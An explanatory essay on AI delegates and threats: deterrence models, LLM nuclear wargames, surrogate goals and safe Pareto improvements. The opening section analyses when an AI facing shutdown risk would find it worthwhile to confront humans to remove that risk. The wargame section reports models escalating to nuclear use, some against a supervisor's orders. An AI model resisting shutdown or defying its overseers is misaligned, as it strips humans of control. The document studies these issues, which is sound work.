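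*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI that faces a risk of shutdown and can confront humans to remove it. Confrontation pays only if the AI values the future enough and the cost of confronting is low enough. A simple version shows how this affects deterrence. Suppose an AI gains 1 for every day it runs, has a daily patience of δ, and faces a chance s of shutdown each day. Its future is worth

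1 / (1 − δ(1 − s))

if it accepts the risk, and 1 / (1 − δ) if it removes the risk completely. With a patience of 0.9 and a one-in-ten daily chance of shutdown, these come to 5.3 and 10, so a penalty of 5 is enough to deter it from confronting anyone. With a patience of 0.99 they come to 9.2 and 100, and the penalty has to be about 91.

Humans may be unable or unwilling to impose a penalty that large. Switching off the data centres that an AI depends on would also cut off the people who use them, so the threat has the same credibility problem as the defender's threat in the threat game. Humans could instead reduce the risk of shutdown. If the daily chance falls to one in a thousand, the penalty needed to deter the more patient AI drops from 91 to about 9. But the AI would have to believe that people will leave it running as long as it behaves, and they have good reasons to keep the option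 of shutting it down.

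## How do language models respond to threats in simulated crises?

In a crisis between two armed states, each side can answer a threat with one of its own, whereas a company can pay or avoid a fine but can't fine the regulator back. The Estonia surveys measured what people believe about automated threats. Other researchers have had language models play the leaders of rival countries to see how the models respond to threats.

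*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which five models ran invented countries. All five escalated, in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to get into arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. The models in both experiments are long out of date, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes similar results from a 2025 experiment with 12 newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's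 orders.

### A nuclear tournament

Payne's own experiment covers threats in much more detail. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. Newer models have since replaced all three.

Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender, through protests, conventional war and nuclear threats, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The models saw a description of each action but not the number the software assigned to it. Territory shifted towards the side whose action had the higher number, and more of it shifted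 when the gap was wider. A side that got far enough ahead won outright.

Nuclear threats seldom made the other side back off. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions that had an observable response, from announcements that nuclear weapons were under consideration upward. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of them. For actions at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike, the rate was 18 or 14 per cent, depending on which of Payne's counts is used. Explicit warnings of the form "if you do this, I will do that" were followed by de-escalation at about the average rate, in 77 of 285 cases (27 per cent).

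These rates would be easier to interpret alongside the rate at which opponents de-escalated after conventional actions. If that rate was also 25 per cent, the nuclear threats made no difference, but if it was only 10 per cent, they helped.

The list of actions included eight concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. In 45 cases (about 7 per cent of all choices), however, a model returned its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which is a withdrawal for a side that has advanced. Payne's conclusion that the models never chose accommodation or withdrawal is therefore slightly too strong.

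A reputation for keeping its word did not always help a model. GPT-5.2's rivals rated its resolve "highly credible" more often than any other model's, but in games without a deadline it reliably held back, and its rivals learned that they could advance safely. In the terms of the threat game, they correctly put the chance of punishment well below one third. Claude matched its signals in 84 per cent of its low-level actions, but went further than it had announced in most of its nuclear-level actions.

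Mutual credibility didn't keep the peace either. When Claude played itself, the game reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended by turn 7. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Each result comes from a single game, so it is weak evidence of what usually happens.

### How deadlines reversed the results

Nine of the games could run up to 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won. The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves.

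| | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. It reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

A side that is behind has more reason to escalate on the last turn than earlier in the game, because it can no longer recover later, will certainly lose if it does nothing, and would face retaliation too late to affect the result. In a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the fifteenth and final turn. It reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", ordered a limited nuclear strike and won. Its earlier restraint also misled its rivals. In another game, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of not following through and predicted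 a conventional offensive, just before GPT-5.2 chose a broad nuclear campaign.

Any player who is losing and cares only about the final score has little reason for restraint on the last turn, so this reversal doesn't require an explanation specific to machines.

However, the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, whoever struck first would probably survive, and success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, defeat would mean prison or execution for the country's leaders. Payne acknowledges that this makes it impossible to isolate the effect of the deadline. The mineral contest is the best evidence that deadlines matter by themselves, because GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in both of its deadline games there even though the scenario text doesn't mention them.

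### What the rules rewarded

Territory decided the winner and went to the side that escalated further, so a player who answered a threat with a concession could expect to lose ground. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths didn't affect the score. Payne's scoring clearly reproduced the challenger's gain in the threat game, but very little of the penalty. The models couldn't see the underlying numbers, but they could see how territory had moved after each turn. Their refusal to concede may therefore have been a sensible response to the rules.

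*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects to another rule. To simulate the confusion of war, the software sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with one up to three steps more severe, but never with a milder one. These accidents caused two of the tournament's three all-out nuclear wars. In both cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action.

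The tournament's most quoted result is that 95 per cent of games involved tactical nuclear use. According to the critique, even the most aggressive model took actions at that level or above at most 11 per cent of the time. Both figures can be right because the games were long. An average game had about 16 turns, in which the two players made about 31 choices in total. If each choice had an independent 5 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 80 per cent of games would include at least one strike.

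Models use nuclear weapons much less often when they answer a single question and have no score to win. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, about half of them crises that could escalate. In those crises, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, but threatened to use them in 8 to 22 per cent. Without human answers to the same questions, we cannot tell whether these rates are high.

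The models also gave different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. For 24 per cent of them, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A rival that tested such a model only once could easily misjudge what it would do.

*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes other AI simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining. In Payne's tournament, by contrast, every game had a winner, partly because the rules awarded a win to whichever side was ahead at the end.

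### Attacking first

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses a much simpler game. In each period, two players choose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ends the game. The prompt ranks the outcomes from best to worst without giving numbers: attacking a player who does nothing, peace, both attacking, and being attacked while doing nothing.

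In the standard version, the players don't know how many periods there will be. Each of the other three versions changes one thing: there is a third player, the players know there will be exactly ten periods, or they can send public messages. Each of four models played each version 20 times, for 320 games. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in an attack.

| | Standard | Three players | Known end | Messages |
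|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All four | 65 | 81 | 100 | 43 |

Most attacks came in the first period, including 51 of the 52 in the standard version. Within a single period, attacking gives a better result whatever the other player does, so the only reason to hold back is the prospect of more peaceful periods. GPT-5 often reasoned that attacking would at least avoid the worst outcome.

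When both players know that the game ends after the tenth period, they have no future to protect in that period, so both should attack. Since they expect this, they have nothing to protect in the ninth period either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period. Some models wrote out this argument in full, and 60 of the 80 games with a known end finished in the first period.

Simply knowing that they could communicate seems to have made the models more peaceful. First-period attacks fell from 51 in the standard version to 33 in the version with communication, even though players could read each other's messages only from the following period. Chupilkin concludes that communication reduced conflict by letting the players signal and build trust, but this seems not to explain a drop that came before anyone had received a message. Only one of the 34 attacks in the communication version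 came after the first period. The models may have expected messages to help later, or the mention of messages may have made the game look cooperative.

The game tests the fear of being attacked better than it tests deterrence. The first attack ends the game, so neither player can threaten to retaliate. The prompt also doesn't specify whether rewards add up from one period to the next, and waiting has no benefit under the interpretation that they don't.

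### Playing a leader

None of these models had a stake, so the lack of one can't explain why Claude Sonnet never attacked in the standard game and GPT-5 nearly always did. It might explain behaviour the models share. Payne suggests that they may treat nuclear weapons as ordinary tools because they don't feel fear. But the models were also playing a role, which could produce the same behaviour.

When Jensen and colleagues changed only the country in a simulated crisis, the models' choices changed considerably. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, although a model loses nothing in either case. In a sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Some of these differences may be good strategy,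 since real countries have different doctrines, but they still come from the role the model was given.

Payne's prompts described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, cunning and dramatic. When Gemini called its unpredictable reputation "a tool", it was partly repeating this description, and Claude used similar language in the same role. Payne answers that the models kept their own styles when playing either leader, which is good evidence that the roles don't fully explain their behavior. But some of the pressure to stand firm applied to both sides. In one scenario, for example, Payne warned both leaders that backing down would cause their allies to defect.

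The models' training text may push them in the same direction. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, note that the published literature on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than ending a crisis or tolerating defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data.

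A model may repeat history instead of responding to events in the game. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, report that in their Napoleonic war games, the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

Later training can counter these habits. According to a Stanford HAI policy brief on Rivera and colleagues' experiment, the most escalatory of the five models was the only one not trained on human feedback, though a single model is weak evidence. Payne suspects that such training also explains GPT-5.2's restraint, but outsiders can't check this.

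Instructions may matter as much as training. League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries. When the AI players set their own aims, they avoided war, even when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers instead told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. The researchers ran each version only a few times, so the finding needs further testing. If it holds, a principal who writes "win the dispute" in a delegate's prompt may be choosing escalation without meaning to.

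League and Dawson's players also described their moves freely, while Payne's chose from a list. Either format can distort the results. A list full of military options may suggest that the player ought to use them. When moves are free, another model often decides what each one achieves, and Matlin (2026) warns in *Position* that its rulings can themselves cause escalation. Matlin argues that today's open-ended war games should serve only as stress tests of AI systems, not as a basis for military planning.

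### Separating the stake from everything else

The model's principal loses nothing in a simulated war, so even a model that would give full weight to its principal's losses has no real ones to weigh. It might take the imaginary losses just as seriously, or it might treat the simulation as a game to win. We can't tell which from these experiments, so they are weak evidence about how the same model would act for a real government.

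Neither the human experts nor the models in Lamparth and colleagues' war game were at risk from its fictional crisis. If the models were more aggressive, the cause must be something other than the lack of a stake, such as their training or the experts' concern about looking reckless. Models also have no stake when they haggle over prices, yet there they tend to settle too readily. Having nothing to lose doesn't seem to make models consistently tougher or weaker.

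A better test would have people and models play the same game, with the same text, options and scoring. Half the people would play for money, which they would lose when punished, and the other half for points. The difference between these two groups would measure the effect of a stake on people, and the difference between the unpaid people and the models would measure everything else. Suppose 60 per cent of paid players backed down after a threat, compared with 30 per cent of unpaid players and 25 per cent of models. A missing stake would then be a good explanation for most of the gap between paid players and models. If 60 per cent of both human groups backed down and the models stayed at 25 per cent, the explanation would have to lie in the models' training or in how they interpreted their role.

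The other explanations need tests of their own, changing one thing at a time:

- To test role-play, describe the same choices and payoffs without any countries or leaders.
- To test the wording, add a deadline to a story and change nothing else.
- To test the scoring, take away points for nuclear damage, so that punishment costs the player something.

League and Dawson propose a similar experiment with one model and one scenario, varying whether players receive a goal and whether they choose from a list. They estimate it would take a few hundred runs. The experiment would help explain where escalation comes from, but would not measure the effect of a stake.

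The most useful version of the experiment for AI delegates would have the model play for a person who really gains or loses money, and tell the model so. If the model then played more carefully than it does for points, this would suggest that it gives real losses more weight than imaginary ones, even though they fall on someone else.

Paying players in a simulated crisis is a limited substitute for the stakes of a war. Losing $20 is far less serious than losing a city, and even unpaid players bring caution they learned from real losses. So even if payment made no difference in the game, a larger stake might.

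## Can threats be steered toward something no one minds losing?

Principals normally want a delegate to care about the losses they would suffer. But the people who build and instruct an AI delegate can give it almost any objective, including a strong wish to prevent something harmless. A rival that knows of this wish can threaten the harmless event instead of a damaging one. The delegate will take the threat just as seriously, but its principal loses nothing if the rival carries out the threat.

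Researchers call a goal added for this purpose a surrogate goal. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann published and named it a year later. In an example from Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, a woman who fears for her life acquires an equally strong wish that nobody ever makes a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. An extortionist who would have threatened to kill her can now threaten to make the sphere instead.

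### A harmless target

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a business example. A rival tells Bob's AI delegate that it will spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob unless he leaves the local market. Bob has told the delegate to care as much about the rival burning $100 of its own money as about the advertisements, so the rival can threaten to burn the money instead.

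Suppose leaving the market would cost Bob $500 and the advertisements would cost him $1,000 in sales. If the delegate refuses, the rival carries out the threat half the time, so refusing also costs Bob $500 on average. A delegate with no reason to prefer either choice might give in 60 per cent of the time.

| | Rival threatens advertisements | Rival threatens to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's average loss from giving in | $300 | $300 |
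| Bob's average loss from carried-out threats | $200 | $0 |
| Rival's average spending on carried-out threats | $20 | $20 |

The rival succeeds as often and spends as much as before, so it has no reason to object. A surrogate goal removes only the damage done when extortion fails, so Bob still loses the market 60 per cent of the time.

Bob could tell the delegate never to give in to threats, but this would make the rival worse off. Baumann warns that extortionists might punish people for adopting such policies, and would aim the punishment at something those people actually value. Bob could also pay the rival to leave him alone, but he would then have to work out how much its threats are worth, which he doesn't need to know if he uses a surrogate goal.

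### What the rival has to believe

A rival that doesn't believe in the surrogate goal will threaten the advertisements, and the delegate will respond as it always did, so Bob is no worse off than before. But he would do even better by only pretending to have changed the delegate, since the rival would waste its threats on a delegate that ignores them. Rivals therefore have good reason to doubt any announcement of a surrogate goal.

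A rival can learn little about a delegate's surrogate goal by watching the delegate, because a good surrogate goal should not affect its behaviour when nobody is making threats. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* concludes that a delegate may have to waste some resources on the surrogate to make it believable, unless its builders can make its goals visible in some other way. A rival with access to the same model and prompt could test the delegate's responses directly, though it would face the same difficulties as in verifying any secret instruction.

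Even a genuine surrogate goal isn't credible if Bob can override the delegate. Once the rival has threatened to burn its own money, giving in would cost Bob $500 and refusing would cost him nothing, so he would want to step in and refuse. A rival that expects this will go back to threatening Bob with advertisements.

For the same reason, it matters when Bob decides how tough the delegate should be. If he decides after giving it the surrogate goal, he will want a delegate that always refuses. In a research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, argues that a principal may have to adopt the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments. The delegate, which counts the burning as a real loss, can then make those commitments itself. The Center also warns that a developer could rule out surrogate goals by accident, for instance by forbidding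 an AI system to change its values without human approval and then being unreachable in a crisis.

### Which target the rival prefers

If the delegate responds identically to both threats, and both cost the rival $100, the rival has no reason to choose the harmless one. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the delegate slightly less willing to give in to threats against the original target. But if a careless rival doesn't notice the surrogate goal, Bob has still changed how his delegate responds to real threats.

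Bob could instead make the surrogate cheaper to threaten, but he may not know how much cheaper it has to be. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, considers a case where only the rivals know what carrying out a threat would cost them, including damage to their reputation and the reactions of third parties. Suppose the advertisements cost a rival anywhere from $80 to $120, with every figure equally likely. If the delegate treats burning $100 as equivalent to the advertisements, half of all rivals will still prefer to advertise. If it treats burning $80 as equivalent, nearly all of them will switch. But carrying out a threat now costs $80, down from an average of $100, so some rivals who would not have made threats before will start. Bob has to weigh the damage he avoids against the extra extortion he attracts.

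Baumann's platinum sphere shows how hard it is to keep the real and surrogate targets equally attractive to threateners. Death threats are illegal and making a sphere is not, so more people might be willing to threaten to make one. Better mining could also make platinum cheap. Burning money is a better surrogate because its cost doesn't depend on technology, although a rival that fears a libel suit over its advertisements may still find burning money safer than running them.

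A rival seeking maximum pressure might threaten both the surrogate and the original target. To prevent this, Baumann proposes a surrogate with no upper limit on how bad it can get, such as a dislike of platinum spheres that grows with their size. A rival can then increase the pressure by threatening a bigger sphere, without adding the original target. Similarly, Bob's delegate could mind the burning of $200 twice as much as the burning of $100.

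Threatening the original target can also be more efficient when one threat affects several people. For example, one advertising campaign might frighten every restaurant owner in a street. If each owner's delegate has a different surrogate goal, the rival would have to threaten each surrogate separately, so it may prefer the campaign. If the delegates all share one surrogate goal, a threat meant for one owner also puts pressure on the rest.

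### Keeping the delegate from guarding the surrogate

A delegate that hates to see money burn might try to prevent it even when nobody is making a threat. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine one that spends its principal's resources campaigning against art installations that burn banknotes. Baumann chose a platinum sphere of an oddly specific size partly to avoid this problem, since such spheres hardly ever occur.

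The delegate could also care about the surrogate only when someone uses it as a threat. It would then be indifferent to the art installation but not to the rival's ultimatum. This requires the delegate to distinguish threats from ordinary trade, which Baumann thinks is quite difficult. "Pay me or I'll sell it to someone else" has the same form as an ultimatum, but it is a normal thing for a seller to say.

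If a delegate could do this reliably, its principal might benefit when a threat is carried out. Baumann suggests choosing a surrogate the principal would welcome. Bob's delegate could be averse to the rival giving $100 to Bob's favourite charity, so that each failed negotiation would help the charity. But a delegate that also guarded this surrogate outside negotiations would obstruct donations Bob wanted, so mistakes would do more harm than if the surrogate were burnt money.

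### Improving a game without predicting it

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to delegates' instructions that is certain to leave no principal worse off than the original instructions would. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the broader idea with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert between them. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert or yield it. The table lists country A's payoff first.

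| | B: army, demand | B: army, yield | B: no army, demand | B: no army, yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: army, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **A: army, yield** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **A: no army, demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **A: no army, yield** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country is better off with an army whatever the other does, so both commissions will raise one. If both then demand the desert, they fight a war worth −3 to each.

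The countries could agree in advance to split the desert and take 1 each. But if each expects its own commission to win the desert and earn 2, both will reject the split. They can't settle this disagreement by working out what rational commissions would do, because the game has several equilibria. In one, A demands and B yields. In another, they do the reverse, and in a third, each demands with probability one quarter.

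Oesterheld and Conitzer's solution is for both countries to forbid their commissions to raise an army. They also tell the commissions to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were worth −3 to each, although it is really worth 1. The commissions now face these payoffs:

| | B: demand | B: yield |
|---|---|---|
| **A: demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **A: yield** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

These are the same numbers as in the top left corner of the original game, so the commissions should make the same choices as before, only without armies. If they would have gone to war, they now clash harmlessly, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. If one would have demanded and the other yielded, they still do, and the countries still get 2 and 0. If both would have yielded, they still do, and each country still gets 1. Neither country can end up worse off, whatever it expected the commissions to do.

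In formal terms, let Γ be the original game and Γˢ the changed one, in which the delegates may have fewer options and different payoffs. Π(Γ) is the outcome when the delegates play Γ, and u gives the principals' true payoffs. Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if

u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ))

holds for every principal with certainty. Nobody has to know Π(Γ). The argument needs only two assumptions about how the two outcomes are related. One is that delegates never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that removing such options doesn't change how they play. The other is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs.

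The assumption about names is the weaker one. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that labels can influence players, as Schelling argued, but leave this out of their model. Language models seem particularly sensitive to labels. The models in Jensen and colleagues' simulated crises made quite different choices when only the country's name changed. A model might well demand the desert more readily when the prompt doesn't mention an army.

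Each country's instruction also has to depend on the other's. If A alone gave up its army, B could send its own and take the desert. Oesterheld and Conitzer have each side submit a conditional instruction, as in program equilibrium, that reverts to an armed demand if the other side's instruction isn't analogous. This requires each country to verify what the other has told its commission. A country can easily see whether the other has raised an army, but it is much harder to see whether the other's commission really treats a harmless clash as a disaster. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, therefore study improvements that rely only on promises whose breach would be visible in play, such as a promise not to use certain options.

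In some games, only one principal has to change its instructions. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that share a resource. Robot 1 can steal from the supply and robot 2 can guard it, which wastes effort for both. Robot 1's owner forbids theft and tells the robot to value each honest outcome as it would have valued the corresponding outcome with theft. Robot 2 then has no reason to guard the supply. If the robots would otherwise have chosen theft and guarding, worth 2 and 4 to their owners, they now share honestly, which is worth 3 and 5.

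These comparisons are always with the original instructions, but a principal may have better options. A country that could commit before its rival might order its commission to demand the desert with an army and earn 2 if the rival yields. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this the "justification gap". Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the rival may resist such an order because it wants a reputation for resisting coercion, or because it has already committed to resisting tricks that would leave it worse off. Neither reason applies to a change that cannot hurt it.

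### Programs that renegotiate

If the two sides can read each other's programs, they can also repair a failed negotiation without changing either delegate's preferences. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two AI assistants choosing a time for their principals to meet. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, as they will if each insists on its own principal's favourite, there is no meeting and both principals get nothing.

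Each principal can add a second stage to its assistant's program. The program first works out what both assistants would do by default. If they would choose different slots, and the other program also renegotiates and proposes the same solution, both take the third slot. Otherwise, the assistant follows its original plan. Countries could similarly replace a war with a lottery in which each country's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

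DiGiovanni and colleagues show that principals who maximise their expected payoff are willing to add such a stage, even if their beliefs about the other side are definite and mistaken. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, nothing changes, and if it does, the result is at least as good. This assumes that the other side won't treat an assistant worse merely because it can renegotiate.

The assistants might still disagree about the solution, for example if one proposes that every clash should end in the first slot and the other proposes the second. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program name a set of outcomes it would accept, which can depend on the other program, and have both programs use a fixed rule to choose among the outcomes both accept. They show that, under similar assumptions, each principal can then secure at least the worst payoff it would get in any efficient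 outcome, meaning one where neither side could do better without the other doing worse. In the meeting example, that payoff is 1.

An assistant can safely accept an outcome worth 1 to the other side. The other side could have had that much by giving way completely, so the offer gives it no reason to bargain harder. But the guarantee is only as valuable as the gap between giving way completely and having no deal, so it adds nothing if the two are equally bad.

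The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that a rival might not read a delegate's program closely, and might instead demand more from every delegate known to renegotiate. Both sides might also raise their demands because they expect a failed negotiation to do less harm. If one of them then meets an opponent that doesn't renegotiate, the higher demand makes a real conflict more likely. To prevent this, a delegate would have to demand only what it would demand if it knew the other side would not renegotiate. The Center's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that readable programs may also make aggressive commitments more credible.

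### How often an improvement exists

The desert game has a simple solution because its unarmed options form a copy of the original game, with a harmless clash in place of the war. Many games have no such copy. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) measured how often improvements exist in games with random payoffs. They generated 50,000 two-player games of each size from three to nine options per player.

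| What the principals can do | Share of games with a safe Pareto improvement |
|---|---|
| Change their delegates' options and objectives | 6% |
| Play a token game | 9% |
| Play a token game and burn money | 11% |
| Play a token game and pay each other | 46% |

In a token game, the players first commit to what they will really do for each combination of symbols they might choose, then choose their symbols, for example by writing them on paper. The real consequences of each combination provide the payoffs, so nobody has to give a delegate false ones.

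The large effect of payments is easiest to see in a game of chicken, in which each of two players either dares or swerves. Each cell shows the payoffs in the original game, followed by those in the token game.

| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 dares** | −9, −9 becomes −6, −9 | 6, 1 stays 6, 1 |
| **Player 1 swerves** | 1, 5 becomes 2, 5 | 3, 3 becomes 3.6, 3 |

If player 1 would have swerved and player 2 would have dared, the players have agreed that player 1 will instead dare, player 2 will swerve, and player 1 will pay 4 to player 2. Their payoffs are 6 and 1 before the payment, so they end up with 2 and 5 instead of 1 and 5.

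The crash remains nearly as bad as before, because the players need the same reasons to swerve in the token game as in the original. If a crash were harmless, neither would swerve. The desert commissions also had to fear a clash, but their countries could make it harmless to themselves because the commissions' payoffs were separate from their own. An AI delegate with no stake of its own makes this separation easy, provided the other side can verify the delegate's objective.

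The 46 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks, because in 33 per cent of all the games only one player could gain, as in the game of chicken, and the other has little reason to take part. Payments also give the players more to disagree about. When both could gain by changing their delegates' objectives, they nearly always preferred the same change, but when both could gain from payments in a token game, their preferences differed in well over half of cases.

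Sauerberg and Oesterheld also propose selling the risk of a bad outcome to an outsider. In a symmetrical version of chicken, a crash leaves the players 24 worse off in total than any other result. They can agree to avoid the real crash but pay 24 to the holder of a security whenever their symbols correspond to a crash. This leaves them as badly off as a real crash would, so they play the token game as before. A buyer who thinks that each player dares one time in six expects the symbols to produce a crash one time in 36 and should pay the players about 0.67 in total for the security. This works in almost any game where the players' interests are not completely opposed, but it requires a buyer who can't influence how they play.

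These percentages don't measure how many real disputes could be improved, because Sauerberg and Oesterheld drew every payoff independently. A war or a price war usually destroys something both sides could have kept, so real conflicts may offer more room for improvement than random games do.

### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether a language model can treat a surrogate threat exactly as it would an ordinary one. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of the company's own money. The model decides whether the owner should give in.

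The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are several generations old. Oesterheld and colleagues compared four methods:

- **Prompting:** a prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** further training on example answers teaches the model to respond to surrogate threats as it did to ordinary ones.
- **Three steps:** the model checks whether the text contains a surrogate threat, translates any such threat into an ordinary one, and responds to the translation. Each step is a separate conversation.
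- **Three steps with a trained translator:** the procedure is the same, but a fine-tuned model does the translation.

To measure success, the researchers calculated the difference between the chance that the changed model gives in to the surrogate threat and the chance that the original model gives in to the ordinary threat. They squared this difference for each scenario and averaged the results. Chances of 40 and 50 per cent, for example, give 0.01, and a perfect method would score zero. They estimated each chance from 20 answers, so luck alone could make two identical models look different. If both really gave in half the time, the average score would be 0.025. They subtracted an estimate of this error from the score.

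Fine-tuning matched the original responses best. The three-step methods came close, and prompting did much worse. GPT-3.5 often refused to translate threats, so its three-step results cover only 55 scenarios.

The three-step methods had the fewest side effects. Oesterheld and colleagues tested for these using 1,216 situations in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The three-step methods changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. Prompting changed them by a little over 5 points when the models reasoned in writing first, and by more than 10 when they didn't. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on standard tests of ability, mostly because it refused more questions, but didn't affect GPT-4.

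Separating the steps helps because the model that makes the final decision is never given the surrogate goal. If the first step finds no surrogate threat, that model receives the original text and answers as usual. If the first step finds one, the model receives only the translated version, so it can't refuse more readily on the grounds that burning money wouldn't harm its user, as it could with the simple prompt.

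The experiment's preliminary runs also revealed a more basic weakness. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as "suspend your campaign or I'll spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas", as readily as to real ones. The researchers suspect that the models' training text contains few truly pointless threats, because someone who makes a strange threat usually has a reason to think it will work. A delegate that gives in to any threat doesn't need a surrogate goal to attract harmless ones, but anyone can extort money from it.

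Other models never gave in to threats, which would have made the test trivial. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore added long instructions telling the models to give in to severe, believable threats and to ignore silly ones. One example of a silly threat was wasting one's own resources on useless actions, which is very close to burning money. With the simple prompt, the model had to follow both this advice and the surrogate goal, and the conflict may partly explain its poor results. Current models follow complicated instructions much better and might do better with a prompt alone.

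The experiment tested only the delegate's responses. No rival chose between the two threats, so the results don't show whether rivals would believe in the surrogate goal or prefer to threaten it. The delegate's only options were to give in or refuse. In a real dispute, Bob might answer negative advertisements with positive ones, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring directly how much other agents can extract from a delegate with each kind of threat. Letting those agents choose the threat would also show whether they switch to the harmless one.

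## Should AI delegates be given something to lose?

A surrogate goal protects a principal from other people's threats, but it does nothing for the people on the other side. If an AI delegate breaks a promise to them or damages their property, they want somebody to bear a loss, and they want the prospect of that loss to influence the delegate beforehand. The loss can fall on a legally liable person or firm, or be paid from money set aside in advance. It can also fall on the AI system itself, if developers train it to care about its own resources or lawmakers give it rights it could forfeit.

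### Making people pay for what a delegate does

Under American agency law, a delegate with authority to make a contract binds its principal to it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) explains that authority covers what the principal asked for and whatever the delegate could reasonably believe the principal wanted. Suppose an employer tells an assistant at 3 p.m. that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day. If the assistant pays $150 for a courier when the post office charges $75, the assistant probably had the authority to do so, and the employer must cover the bill.

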